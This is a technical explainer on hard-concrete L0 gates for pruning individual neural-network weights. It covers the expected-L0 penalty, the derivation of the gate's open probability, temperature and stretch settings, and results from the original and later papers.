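# Hard-concrete L0 gates on individual weights, with a Lagrange multiplier to set the sparsity

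## Zero weights, gates and density

Hard-concrete L0 gating trains sparse neural networks, in which many of the weights are exactly zero. Weights are the numbers by which a network multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. Training adjusts them in small steps to lower a loss, a score of how badly the network does on its data. The method multiplies each weight by a gate, a random number from 0 to 1, and training adjusts both the weight and the probability that its gate is nonzero. A gate that ends at 0 removes its weight from the network.

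Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) introduced the method in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, using a fixed, hand-chosen penalty on open gates. Finding the penalty that leaves a given number of weights takes trial and error, so Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, let the user set the share of open gates and learned the penalty during training.

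Compression researchers want zero weights because a computer can skip any multiplication by zero and store the remaining weights compactly. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) gives these two savings as the reason for the field. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, want fewer connections to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand for that purpose in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

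### Counting weights and shrinking weights

The L0 norm of a list of weights is the number of entries that are not zero. For a list $\theta$ with $|\theta|$ entries,

$$\|\theta\|_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{|\theta|} \mathbb{I}[\theta_j \neq 0],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The list (3, 0.5, 0, −0.01) has an L0 norm of 3. Doubling every entry leaves the count at 3, whereas a norm in the strict mathematical sense would double, and for this reason some authors prefer "pseudo-norm".

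To make a network sparse, one can add $\lambda\|\theta\|_0$ to the training loss. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is the amount each nonzero weight adds to the loss. Louizos and colleagues point out that the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two rules statisticians have long used to choose between models, correspond to particular values of $\lambda$.

Two other penalties are far more common in practice. The L2 penalty (weight decay) adds up the squares of the weights, and the L1 penalty (the lasso, in regression) adds up their absolute values. Both depend on how large a weight is, so both shrink the weights they keep. A single weight is enough to see the difference. Suppose the data alone would put the weight at $a$, and that moving it to $\theta$ costs $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$ in data loss. With a penalty coefficient of 0.5, the best values are these:

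| Penalty | Best weight when a = 3 | Best weight when a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (0.5 times the square) | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| L1 (0.5 times the absolute value) | 2.5 | 0 |
| L0 (0.5 if the weight is not zero) | 3 | 0 |

The L2 penalty halves both weights but removes neither. The L1 penalty shrinks each weight by 0.5, stopping at zero, so it removes the small weight but also shrinks the large one. The L0 penalty either removes a weight or leaves it unchanged. Removing the small weight raises the data loss by 0.08 but lowers the penalty by 0.5, so it is removed. The large weight stays because removing it would raise the data loss by 4.5 for the same reduction in penalty.

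The exact zero in the L1 row also depends on solving the one-weight problem in closed form. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that under ordinary gradient-based training, the lasso penalty yields small values, not zeros. Srinivas, Subramanya and Babu (2016), in *Training Sparse Neural Networks*, likewise call L1 penalties often insufficient for deep networks. One can delete the small values afterwards, but then the penalty only shrinks the weights, and the deletion rule makes the network sparse.

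### Why the count resists training

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, uses the slope of the loss to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. As a function of one weight, the L0 norm is 1 everywhere except at zero, where it is 0. Its slope is zero at every nonzero weight, so adding the norm to the loss as a penalty changes none of the training steps. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) states more generally that gradient-based learning is impractical on a piecewise constant function.

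It is also impossible to try every pattern of present and absent weights. Each of $n$ weights is either present or absent, so there are $2^n$ patterns. Twenty weights have about a million patterns, and 300 weights have about $2 \times 10^{90}$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a common size in language models, the number of patterns has about five million digits. Scoring each pattern would also require training the weights it keeps.

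### Free weight times gate

Louizos and colleagues start by splitting each weight in two:

$$\theta_j = \tilde{\theta}_j z_j, \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}_j$ is the free weight, an ordinary trainable parameter, and $z_j$ is the gate. Their product $\theta_j$ is the effective weight, which the network uses. Gallego-Posada and colleagues note that the free weight is practically never exactly zero under the usual training procedures, so counting nonzero effective weights is equivalent to counting open gates.

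So far this only restates the problem, since a gate that is either 0 or 1 has no slope either. The next step is to make the gate random. Let $z_j$ be a Bernoulli variable, a coin flip that gives 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise, and let training adjust $\pi_j$. The number of open gates now varies from one flip to the next, but its average is simply

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\theta\|_0\big] = \sum_{j=1}^{|\theta|} \pi_j.$$

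This is the expected L0. Three gates with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an expected L0 of 1.5, and raising any one of the probabilities by 0.01 raises the sum by 0.01. The count has become a smooth function with a slope of 1 in every direction. The full training objective is the average data loss plus the price of the expected count:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{\theta} \odot z)\big] + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{|\theta|} \pi_j,$$

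where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and $\mathcal{L}$ is the data loss.

An average over patterns can never be lower than the value for the best single pattern. The averaged objective is therefore an upper bound on the best value of the original one, as Li and Ji (2019) observe in *L0-ARM*. If every probability reaches 0 or 1, nothing random is left and the two objectives agree.

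The data loss is harder. With one gate, its average is $\pi\mathcal{L}(1) + (1-\pi)\mathcal{L}(0)$, where $\mathcal{L}(1)$ is the loss with the weight present and $\mathcal{L}(0)$ the loss without it. The slope in $\pi$ is $\mathcal{L}(1) - \mathcal{L}(0)$, which measures how much worse the network does with the weight than without it. Computing this difference requires running the network both with and without the weight. With $n$ gates, each difference must also be averaged over every setting of the other $n-1$ gates, and the number of settings is again exponential in $n$.

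Sampling one pattern per training step avoids the sum but gives no useful slope for $\pi_j$. A program flips the coin by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and opening the gate if the number falls below $\pi_j$. A tiny change in $\pi_j$ almost never changes the outcome, so backpropagation, which computes every slope in a single backward pass through the network, returns zero for $\pi_j$.

### Earlier ways past the coin flip

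Louizos and colleagues name three existing methods for this problem and find a drawback in each.

REINFORCE, an estimator from reinforcement learning, does not need a slope through the gate. It multiplies the loss of the sampled network by a factor that depends on whether the gate was open or closed. If $\pi_j$ is the sigmoid of a trainable number $a_j$ (an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1), Bengio and colleagues show that the average of $(z_j - \pi_j)\mathcal{L}$ is exactly the true slope in $a_j$, but its variance is high. For a gate with $\pi = 0.5$ whose weight lowers the loss slightly, from 2.01 to 2.00, the true slope in $a$ is −0.0025. The estimator returns +1.000 when the gate is open and −1.005 when it is closed. It would take roughly 160,000 samples of the gate to reduce the typical error of the average to the size of the slope.

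Subtracting a baseline of about 2 from the loss would remove nearly all the noise in this toy case. In a network with millions of gates flipping together, the loss changes for reasons unrelated to any given gate, and a good baseline is harder to find. Louizos and colleagues object that existing corrections require either auxiliary models or several evaluations of the network.

The straight-through estimator is cruder and takes less computation. On the forward pass it samples the gate as open (1) or closed (0), and on the backward pass it treats the gate as if it had been equal to $\pi$. Louizos and colleagues object that the estimate is biased, meaning wrong even on average, because it ignores the sampling step. Suppose the loss as a function of one gate is $(z - 0.4)^2$, which is lowest at 0.4, a value an on-off gate can't take. The loss is 0.36 with the gate open and 0.16 with it closed,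 so the gate ought to close, and the true slope of the expected loss with respect to $\pi$ is +0.2. At $\pi = 0.1$ the straight-through estimate averages −0.6, which pushes the gate open.

It is less clear how much this bias matters in practice, since biased slopes can still be useful for pruning. Srinivas and colleagues trained per-weight gates with straight-through slopes, rounding each gate at 0.5 instead of sampling it. They cut LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, from 431,000 weights to about 18,000, while accuracy went from 99.20% to 99.19%. In AlexNet, a larger image classifier, they kept 5.9 million of 60.9 million weights and lost about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy.

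The third method replaces the coin flip with a smoother random gate. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, add random noise to the gate's parameter and pass the result through a sigmoid instead of a hard step. The gate then takes values between 0 and 1, and backpropagation works as usual. A setting called the temperature controls how close the values tend to be to 0 or 1. They become exactly 0 or 1 only in the limit of zero temperature, where the slope disappears again. At any usable temperature, no gate is exactly zero during training, so the program can't skip any weights. Louizos and colleagues see this as the method's drawback.

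Their own proposal, the hard-concrete distribution, stretches and clips the concrete distribution so that exact zeros and ones occur with positive probability. Li and Ji object that its gradients are still biased with respect to the coin-flip objective. Their alternative keeps true coin flips, runs the network on two linked sets of them and compares the losses. This gives an unbiased gradient estimate but requires one extra forward pass. They tested it only with gates shared by many weights, so their experiments do not show which estimator is better with one gate per weight.

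### Density

Counts of nonzero weights are hard to compare across networks of different sizes, so most of this literature uses density, the L0 norm divided by the number of weights. A layer with a tenth of its weights nonzero has a density of 10%. Many papers instead report sparsity, the fraction of weights that are zero, which for this layer is 90%.

While the gates are random, density is measured by the expected density, which is the expected L0 divided by the number of gates. The realised density is the share of weights that are nonzero once the gates are fixed for the finished network. The two can differ greatly. If every gate in a layer is open with probability 0.3, the expected density is 30%, but rounding each gate at 0.5 closes them all, so the realised density is zero. The target density is the figure the user asks for. *Federated Learning With L0 Constraint Via Probabilistic Gates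 For Sparsity* (2025) formulates the task as minimising the loss subject to a density no greater than the target.

### One gate per weight or one per neuron

A gate can multiply a single weight or a group of weights. With one gate per weight, the zeros can fall anywhere in the matrix, so the sparsity is called unstructured. A gate shared by a group, such as all the weights leaving one neuron, removes them together when it closes, which is called structured sparsity. The expected number of nonzero weights is then the sum, over all gates, of each gate's probability of being open times the number of weights in its group.

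In the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, per-weight gating needs 16,777,216 gates. Using one gate per input neuron needs 4,096, each controlling 4,096 weights. At a density of 10%, both schemes keep about 1.7 million weights. Neuron gates keep all the connections of about 410 input neurons and delete the rest, so the result can be stored as a smaller, ordinary matrix. Per-weight gates can leave every neuron in place with about 410 connections each, scattered without any pattern.

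Scattered zeros are hard to exploit for speed. Li and Ji attribute this to irregular memory access, which makes poor use of parallel processors, and the survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) finds that structured pruning is still much faster on current hardware. It also finds that unstructured pruning generally preserves more accuracy per weight removed. This is to be expected, since per-weight gates can produce every pattern of zeros that neuron gates can, and many more. Interpretability researchers have a simpler reason to prune individual weights, because removing whole neurons doesn't thin out the connections between those that remain.

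Louizos and colleagues present their method with one gate per weight, but in all their experiments they used one gate per input neuron in fully connected layers and one per output feature map (the grid of values that a single filter produces) in convolutional layers. Gallego-Posada and colleagues did the same in their main setup. Success with shared gates does not establish that 16.8 million separate gates will train as well as 4,096. A shared gate receives the summed slopes of all the weights in its group, while a per-weight gate receives only the slope from its own weight.

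### Magnitude pruning

The added complexity of hard-concrete gates is justified only if they improve on magnitude pruning, a much simpler method that removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. The older version of magnitude pruning trains the network, removes some of the weights, retrains the rest and repeats. Gale and colleagues used a gradual version, which sorts the weights at intervals during training and sets a growing share of the smallest to zero, but lets a removed weight return if later updates make it large enough. Gao and colleagues also enforce sparsity by size instead of with learned gates, keeping only the largest entries of every weight matrix after each training step.

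Magnitude pruning reaches the requested density exactly, because the user chooses how many of the largest weights to keep, and it needs no gate parameters. Gallego-Posada and colleagues single out its weak point, the assumption that a weight's size is a reasonable measure of its importance. A weight of 0.01 on an input of 1,000 contributes 10 to the next neuron, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of 0.001 contributes 0.0005, yet magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight. A learned gate can in principle keep the weight that contributes more, because the gate's gradient comes from the loss and not from the weight's size alone.

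## The hard-concrete gate and the expected-L0 penalty

Louizos and colleagues build the hard-concrete gate by stretching a concrete gate's range slightly beyond 0 and 1, then clipping the result to that interval. Clipping moves the probability below 0 to exactly 0 and the probability above 1 to exactly 1. Between 0 and 1, the gate still varies smoothly with its parameter.

### From random noise to a gate

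To sample one gate, a program draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and converts it to logistic noise:

$$L = \log u - \log(1-u).$$

This noise is zero when $u = 0.5$, negative below that and positive above it. The program then adds the location $\log\alpha$, divides by the temperature $\beta$, and applies the sigmoid $\sigma$:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{L + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right).$$

The result $s$ is an ordinary concrete gate, strictly between 0 and 1. The last two steps stretch it to the interval from $\gamma$ to $\zeta$ and clip it:

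$$\bar{s} = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s})).$$

Training learns only the location. Louizos and colleagues fixed the other values at $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, taking the temperature from a recommendation by Maddison and colleagues. Gallego-Posada and colleagues kept all three values. Here are three draws of a gate with these settings and a location of 0.5:

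| Uniform draw u | Logistic noise L | Concrete gate s | Stretched value | Gate z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.944 | 0.025 | −0.070 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.847 | 0.373 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.983 | 1.079 | 1 |

This gate is exactly 0 when $u$ is below about 0.109 and exactly 1 when $u$ is above 0.75. It is therefore closed about 10.9% of the time, fully open 25% of the time, and between 0 and 1 the remaining 64.1% or so.

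Other kinds of noise would also work, as long as there is a formula for the probability that the stretched value falls below 0 or below 1. Louizos and colleagues chose the concrete distribution because it is closely related to a coin flip. Maddison and colleagues prove that rounding $s$ at 0.5 gives 1 with probability $\sigma(\log\alpha)$ and 0 otherwise. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) replaces the logistic noise with Gaussian noise, on the grounds that the logistic distribution's heavier tails make the gradient estimates noisier. Its gates switch whole input features on and off, so its evidence concerns shared gates rather than gates on individual weights.

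### The probability that a gate is open

The expected-L0 penalty uses the probability that $z$ is not zero. Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026), in *DPMA*, derive this probability line by line for a method that removes whole blocks of a language model and uses gates shared by all the weights in a block. The same derivation holds for a gate on a single weight.

Clipping leaves the gate nonzero when the stretched value is positive, which means

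$$s > \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta-\gamma}.$$

With the standard settings the threshold is 1/12. The sigmoid is an increasing function whose inverse is $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, so applying the inverse to both sides gives

$$\frac{L+\log\alpha}{\beta} > \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad L > \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \log\alpha.$$

Only $L$ is random here. Since $L \le c$ exactly when $u \le \sigma(c)$, and $u$ is uniform, the probability that $L \le c$ is $\sigma(c)$. The probability that $L$ exceeds $c$ is then $1-\sigma(c) = \sigma(-c)$. Substituting the threshold for $c$ gives the formula that Louizos and colleagues use:

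$$p = \Pr(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

With the standard settings, $-\beta\log(-\gamma/\zeta) = \frac{2}{3}\log 11 \approx 1.599$, so $p = \sigma(\log\alpha + 1.599)$. The example gate has $p = \sigma(2.099) \approx 0.891$, which matches the 10.9% of draws that close it. A gate with $\log\alpha = 0$ is therefore open 83% of the time, and $\log\alpha$ must fall below −1.599 before the gate is closed more often than open.

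The minus sign in $\log(-\gamma/\zeta)$ is necessary because $\gamma$ is negative, so $\gamma/\zeta$ has no real logarithm. *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2024), a tutorial with code, omits this sign in the printed penalty. The Captum software library includes a ready-made module for these gates.

Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, stress that a gate's probability of being open is not its average value. The example gate is nonzero 89% of the time, but its average value is only about 0.61. The penalty depends on the probability of being nonzero, so a draw of 0.01 counts as much as a draw of 1. A network can therefore compensate for a half-open gate with a larger free weight, but it still incurs the full penalty.

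### The training loss

Replacing the coin flips with hard-concrete gates gives the full objective:

$$\mathcal{R}(\tilde\theta, \log\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(h(x_i;\,\tilde\theta\odot z),\,y_i\big)\right] + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{|\theta|}\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_j-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

The first term is the loss of the network $h$ on $N$ training examples, with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, averaged over the noise. The second term is the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ times the expected L0, which has an exact formula and so needs no sampling.

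Louizos and colleagues write their coefficients as a constant divided by the number of training examples $N$, such as $0.1/N$. Gallego-Posada and colleagues instead divide the expected L0 by the number of weights, so the same coefficient means something different in each paper. Their small network for handwritten digits has about 266,000 weights and is trained on 50,000 images. For this network, a coefficient of $0.1/N$ adds 0.000002 to the penalty for each open gate, or about 0.53 when every gate is open. The equivalent coefficient under the second convention is therefore about 0.53.

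### Moving the randomness out of the parameters

Differentiating the first term requires the reparameterisation trick, which rewrites a random quantity as a fixed function of its parameters and some noise that does not depend on them. Maddison and colleagues illustrate it with a normal variable of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which can be sampled by drawing standard normal noise $\varepsilon$ and computing $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. Once $\varepsilon$ is known, the sample can be differentiated with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

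The randomness in the hard-concrete gate comes from a uniform draw $u$, whose distribution doesn't depend on $\log\alpha$. The program can therefore hold $u$ fixed, compute the slope of the loss with respect to $\log\alpha$ through $z$, and average this slope over many draws. The average gives the true slope of the expected loss because $z$ has corners where the clipping begins, but no jumps. The same method fails for a coin-flip gate, which jumps between 0 and 1 and has zero slope everywhere else, so the average misses the effect of the jump.

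That averaged loss still differs from the coin-flip loss because a hard-concrete gate can take values between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1. This difference causes the bias that Li and Ji object to. The gradient is right on average for the objective written above.

### Two slopes on the location

Each gate's location receives one slope from the penalty and another from the data loss. Since the slope of a sigmoid is its value times one minus its value, the penalty's slope is

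$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\log\alpha_j}\,\lambda p_j = \lambda\,p_j(1-p_j).$$

For the example gate, the slope is $0.097\lambda$. Bagrow and Bongard note that the slope is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it is $0.25\lambda$, and vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Because the slope is never negative, gradient descent on the penalty always lowers the location, and only the data loss can raise it.

The data loss reaches the location through the effective weight, the gate, the stretch and the sigmoid. Multiplying the slopes along that path gives

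$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\log\alpha_j} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_j}\;\tilde\theta_j\;\dfrac{\zeta-\gamma}{\beta}\;s_j(1-s_j) & \text{if } 0<\bar{s}_j<1,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the stretched value lies outside the range from 0 to 1, clipping sets the gate to exactly 0 or 1, and a small change in the location doesn't change the gate. The free weight's gradient is $z_j\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta_j$. When the sampled gate is 0, the data therefore change neither the free weight nor the location in that step. When it is 1, they change only the free weight, and when it is fractional, they change both.

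Suppose the example gate has a free weight of 0.8 and a penalty coefficient of 0.01, and the loss falls by 0.05 per unit increase in the effective weight. With the draw $u = 0.3$, the gate's slope in the location is 0.421, so the data slope is $-0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.421 \approx -0.0168$. The penalty slope is about +0.0010, so the update raises the location. With the other two draws in the table, the data slope is zero and the penalty lowers the location slightly. Averaged over all draws, the gate's slope is about 0.21. If the loss falls at the same rate for every draw, the average data slope is about −0.0084, more than eight times the size of the penalty slope.

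Louizos and colleagues describe the many zero slopes as a drawback of the method but expect them to do little harm, since neural networks train well with rectified linear units, which also have a slope of zero over half their range. The comparison is less reassuring for a gate that is nearly shut. At a location of −4, about 92% of draws give exactly 0, so a data slope reaches the location in only about 8% of steps. The formula also contains the free weight as a factor, so a small free weight gives its gate a small data slope, even if the connection might become useful with a larger weight. Learned gates therefore depend partly on weight size, which is what magnitude pruning relies on.

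### One training step

With one gate per weight, a training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples and draw one uniform number $u_j$ for every gate.
2. Compute $s_j$, stretch it, and clip it to get the gate $z_j$.
3. Multiply each free weight by its gate to get the effective weight, and run the network on the batch with these effective weights.
4. Compute the data loss, then add $\lambda$ times the sum of the open probabilities $p_j$.
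5. Backpropagate through the whole computation, which gives a slope for every free weight and every location.
6. Update the free weights and the locations with the optimiser. Discard the noise.

Each training step draws new noise, so the same gate can be 0 in one step and 1 in the next. Louizos and colleagues drew a single set of gates for each batch, which made the gradients noisier but kept the computation to that of an ordinary forward pass. On CIFAR, they split each batch between two processors, and each processor drew its own set. After training, a fixed rule replaces each random gate with one number.

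Gallego-Posada and colleagues initialize each gate's location to $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ plus a little noise, where $\rho$ corresponds to a dropout rate, the share of units that an ordinary dropout network switches off at random during training. With $\rho = 0.3$, the location starts near 0.85. The stretch adds 1.599 to this inside the sigmoid, so each gate starts open with probability 0.92 rather than 0.7.

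### What an open gate costs in information

Louizos and colleagues also give the penalty a Bayesian interpretation. A spike-and-slab prior, a standard device for sparse Bayesian models, assumes that each weight is exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise comes from a broad distribution such as a normal one (the slab). Computing what the data then imply about every weight is intractable. Variational inference instead fits a simpler distribution $q$, here another spike-and-slab, by minimising a quantity called the variational free energy:

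$$\mathcal{F} = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)] + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big) + \sum_j q(z_j{=}1)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta_j\mid z_j{=}1)\,\|\,p(\theta_j\mid z_j{=}1)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fitted distribution is from the prior, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The first term measures the fit to the data $\mathcal{D}$, the second measures how far the gate probabilities have moved from the prior, and the third measures how much information each weight stores when its gate is open.

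Two changes turn this expression into the L0 objective. The first is to use a single value for each free weight and assume that every open weight adds the same number of nats, $\lambda$. The third term then becomes $\lambda\sum_j\pi_j$, which is $\lambda$ times the expected L0. The second is to drop the gates' divergence term. Dividing by $N$ gives the average loss plus the expected L0 times $\lambda/N$, so a coefficient of $0.1/N$ in the experiments corresponds to 0.1 nats per open weight.

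The argument depends mostly on the assumption that specifying any nonzero weight takes the same fixed number of nats. Under an ordinary continuous prior, specifying a weight exactly would take infinitely many. Louizos and colleagues justify a finite number by imagining a separate prior for each weight that adapts to the fitted value until specifying the weight takes only about $\lambda$ nats. The derivation does not determine $\lambda$, or explain why a weight that needs six accurate digits should take as many nats as one that needs only a sign.

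Dropping the gate term also means that the L0 objective is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the data. The free energy is such a bound, but the gate term is never negative, so removing it puts the objective below the free energy. The omitted term can be large. If the prior opens a binary gate 10% of the time and training opens it 90% of the time, the gate's divergence is 1.76 nats, whereas an L0 penalty of 0.1 nats per open gate adds only 0.09 nats in expectation. Louizos and colleagues call the objective "a close surrogate" to the variational bound and recommend keeping the gate term when the uncertainty of the gates matters. *Entropy-Regularized Probabilistic Gates for Sparse Model Discovery in Scarce-Data Federated Learning* (2026) keeps it, using their formula for the divergence between two hard-concrete distributions.

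Bagrow and Bongard instead set the penalty using the Bayesian information criterion, which gives each parameter a penalty of half the logarithm of the number of training examples. They gate the terms of learned functions, with some gates controlling a single coefficient and others controlling all the coefficients of a spline curve. For 50,000 examples, the penalty would be about 5.4 nats per parameter, roughly 54 times the 0.1 nats in the digit experiments of Louizos and colleagues. Bagrow and Bongard still multiply it by an adjustable factor, since random gates and small batches break the assumptions behind the criterion. The user therefore still has to choose $\lambda$, although the information-theoretic reading makes it easier to interpret.

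### Adding weight decay

The L0 penalty leaves the sizes of the surviving weights alone, so one may want weight decay as well. With coin-flip gates, the expected sum of squared effective weights is $\sum_j\pi_j\tilde\theta_j^2$. The same calculation with hard-concrete gates would put the average of $z_j^2$ in place of $\pi_j$, so the penalty would also shrink fractional gates. Louizos and colleagues avoid this by dividing each effective weight by its gate whenever the gate is nonzero. The gate cancels, leaving

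$$\sum_j p_j\,\tilde\theta_j^2.$$

If $c$ is the weight-decay coefficient, the gradient of this term is $2c\,p_j\tilde\theta_j$ with respect to the free weight and $c\,\tilde\theta_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$ with respect to the location. A free weight therefore decays more slowly as its gate closes. The location's gradient has the same form as the one from the L0 penalty, so weight decay in effect raises the penalty on an open gate from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + c\,\tilde\theta_j^2$. The increase is greatest for free weights with the largest magnitude. Gallego-Posada and colleagues later blocked the gradient from this extra penalty because it closed too many gates.

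### The first experiments

Louizos and colleagues showed that hard-concrete gates can remove neurons and filters, but their experiments used only shared gates and did not test one gate per weight.

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* trained a network on MNIST handwritten digits, with three layers of 784, 300 and 100 inputs. A single penalty coefficient of $0.1/N$ left 219, 214 and 100 inputs, which works out to about 69,000 of the original 266,000 weights, and gave a test error of 1.4%. A separate coefficient for each layer left 266, 88 and 33 inputs, or about 26,600 weights, with an error of 1.8%. The three earlier methods in the comparison also had errors of 1.8%, and the smallest of their networks had about 28,100 weights.

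The comparison was less favourable on LeNet-5, the convolutional digit classifier. With separate coefficients, the gates left about 6,200 of its 431,000 weights at an error of 1.0%. An earlier Bayesian method by Louizos, Ullrich and Welling had the same error with about 2,800. That method removed parts of the network only after training all of it. The gates closed during training, so they could in principle have reduced the computation needed for training.

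Louizos and colleagues put gates in a Wide ResNet, a much larger convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. With a coefficient of $0.001/N$, the median error over five runs was 3.83% on CIFAR-10 and 18.75% on CIFAR-100. The same network with dropout had errors of 3.89% and 18.85%. Doubling the coefficient raised the errors to 3.93% and 19.04%. These differences are small, and the dropout figures came from another paper.

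For these larger networks, Louizos and colleagues reported the expected number of arithmetic operations during training, computed from the gate probabilities, but not the networks' size once the gates were fixed. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same penalty and learning rate, the fixed gates removed nothing.

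## Temperature, stretch and the fixed network

In the CIFAR-10 run whose fixed gates removed nothing, about 8% of the shared gates were closed at any one training step. A network can have many closed gates during training and none afterwards because different formulas convert a gate's location into its chance of being open and into its final value. The temperature and the stretch interval affect both the chance and the final value.

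### What the two settings do

A smaller temperature $\beta$ pushes the sigmoid's input further from zero, so the concrete gate $s$ lands nearer to 0 or 1. At $\beta = 1$ and a location of 0, $s$ equals the uniform draw $u$, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. When $\beta$ is below 1, the values concentrate near 0 and 1.

The stretch interval determines how close $s$ must be to 0 or 1 for clipping to make it exactly 0 or 1. With the standard interval from −0.1 to 1.1, clipping turns every $s$ below 1/12 into 0 and every $s$ above 11/12 into 1. An interval from −0.5 to 1.5 moves those thresholds to 1/4 and 3/4.

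The probability of a value strictly between 0 and 1 is the probability of a nonzero gate minus the probability of a gate at exactly 1:

$$\Pr(0<z<1) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{1-\gamma}{\zeta-1}\right).$$

At a location of 0, the formula gives these values:

| Temperature | Stretch interval | Exactly 0 | Strictly between | Exactly 1 |
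|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 2/3 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 2/3 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Only draws strictly between 0 and 1 pass a data slope to the location, so a gate receives one in 12% of steps at temperature 0.1, compared with 66% at 2/3. These slopes are larger at the lower temperature because the gate's slope contains a factor of $1/\beta$, and the average over all draws hardly changes (0.22 at 2/3, 0.25 at 0.1). But the estimate of that average is much noisier. If the loss responds to the effective weight at a constant rate, reaching the same relative accuracy takes about 13 times as many draws at 0.1 as at 2/3.

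A high-temperature gate receives a gradient from the data loss in most training steps, but the network then trains mostly with fractional gates rather than with weights that are fully present or absent.

Changing the temperature or the stretch also changes the density, even if the gate locations stay the same. For example, widening the stretch to −0.5 and 1.5 lowers the open probability at a location of 0 from 0.83 to 0.68. A penalty coefficient tuned for one pair of settings may therefore be wrong for another.

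### Where the usual values come from

Maddison and colleagues recommended the temperature of 2/3 for the ordinary concrete distribution, and Louizos and colleagues gave no reason for their choice of stretch interval. Most later work has copied the temperature and both ends of the interval. Gale and colleagues used the same values for every translation model they trained with per-weight gates.

Gale and colleagues tried other temperatures on ResNet-50, an image classifier, again with one gate per weight. This was one of several changes they made to try to fix runs that never became both sparse and accurate, and it didn't help. The runs failed under every other setting too, so we can learn little from this about which temperature is best when training works.

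*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the hard-concrete gate without a temperature, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Its own method lowers a similar sharpness setting from 0.5 to nearly 0 during training, so that a soft count of open gates gradually approaches the true count. But its gates have no noise, and each one controls a whole attention head or a channel of a layer. Lowering the temperature of a random gate on a single weight would also make nonzero gradients from the data loss rarer, which doesn't happen in the same way with a noise-free gate.

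None of these experiments varies only the temperature in a setting where the method works. The standard values are a reasonable default, but they are based more on convention than on experiments comparing them with other values.

### How open the gates start

With a starting location of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, the dropout rate $\rho$ is the probability that a gate falls below one half, not the probability that it is closed. Gallego-Posada and colleagues give the exact relation:

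$$\Pr(z\neq0) = \frac{1-\rho}{1-(1-\psi)\rho}, \qquad \psi = \left(\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With the standard settings, $\psi$ is about 0.202, so $\rho = 0.3$ gives an initial expected density of 92.03% and $\rho = 0.05$ gives 98.95%. Closing 30% of the gates from the first step would require $\rho$ to be about 0.68.

In the original paper, Louizos and colleagues write that they choose the location so that $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ is close to the dropout rate, but this probably should have said one minus the dropout rate. Taken literally, their description gives a location of −2.197 for a dropout rate of 10%, and only 35% of the gates would start open. Gale and colleagues report +2.197 for the same rate, which opens 98% of the gates, and the formula of Gallego-Posada and colleagues has the same sign as Gale's.

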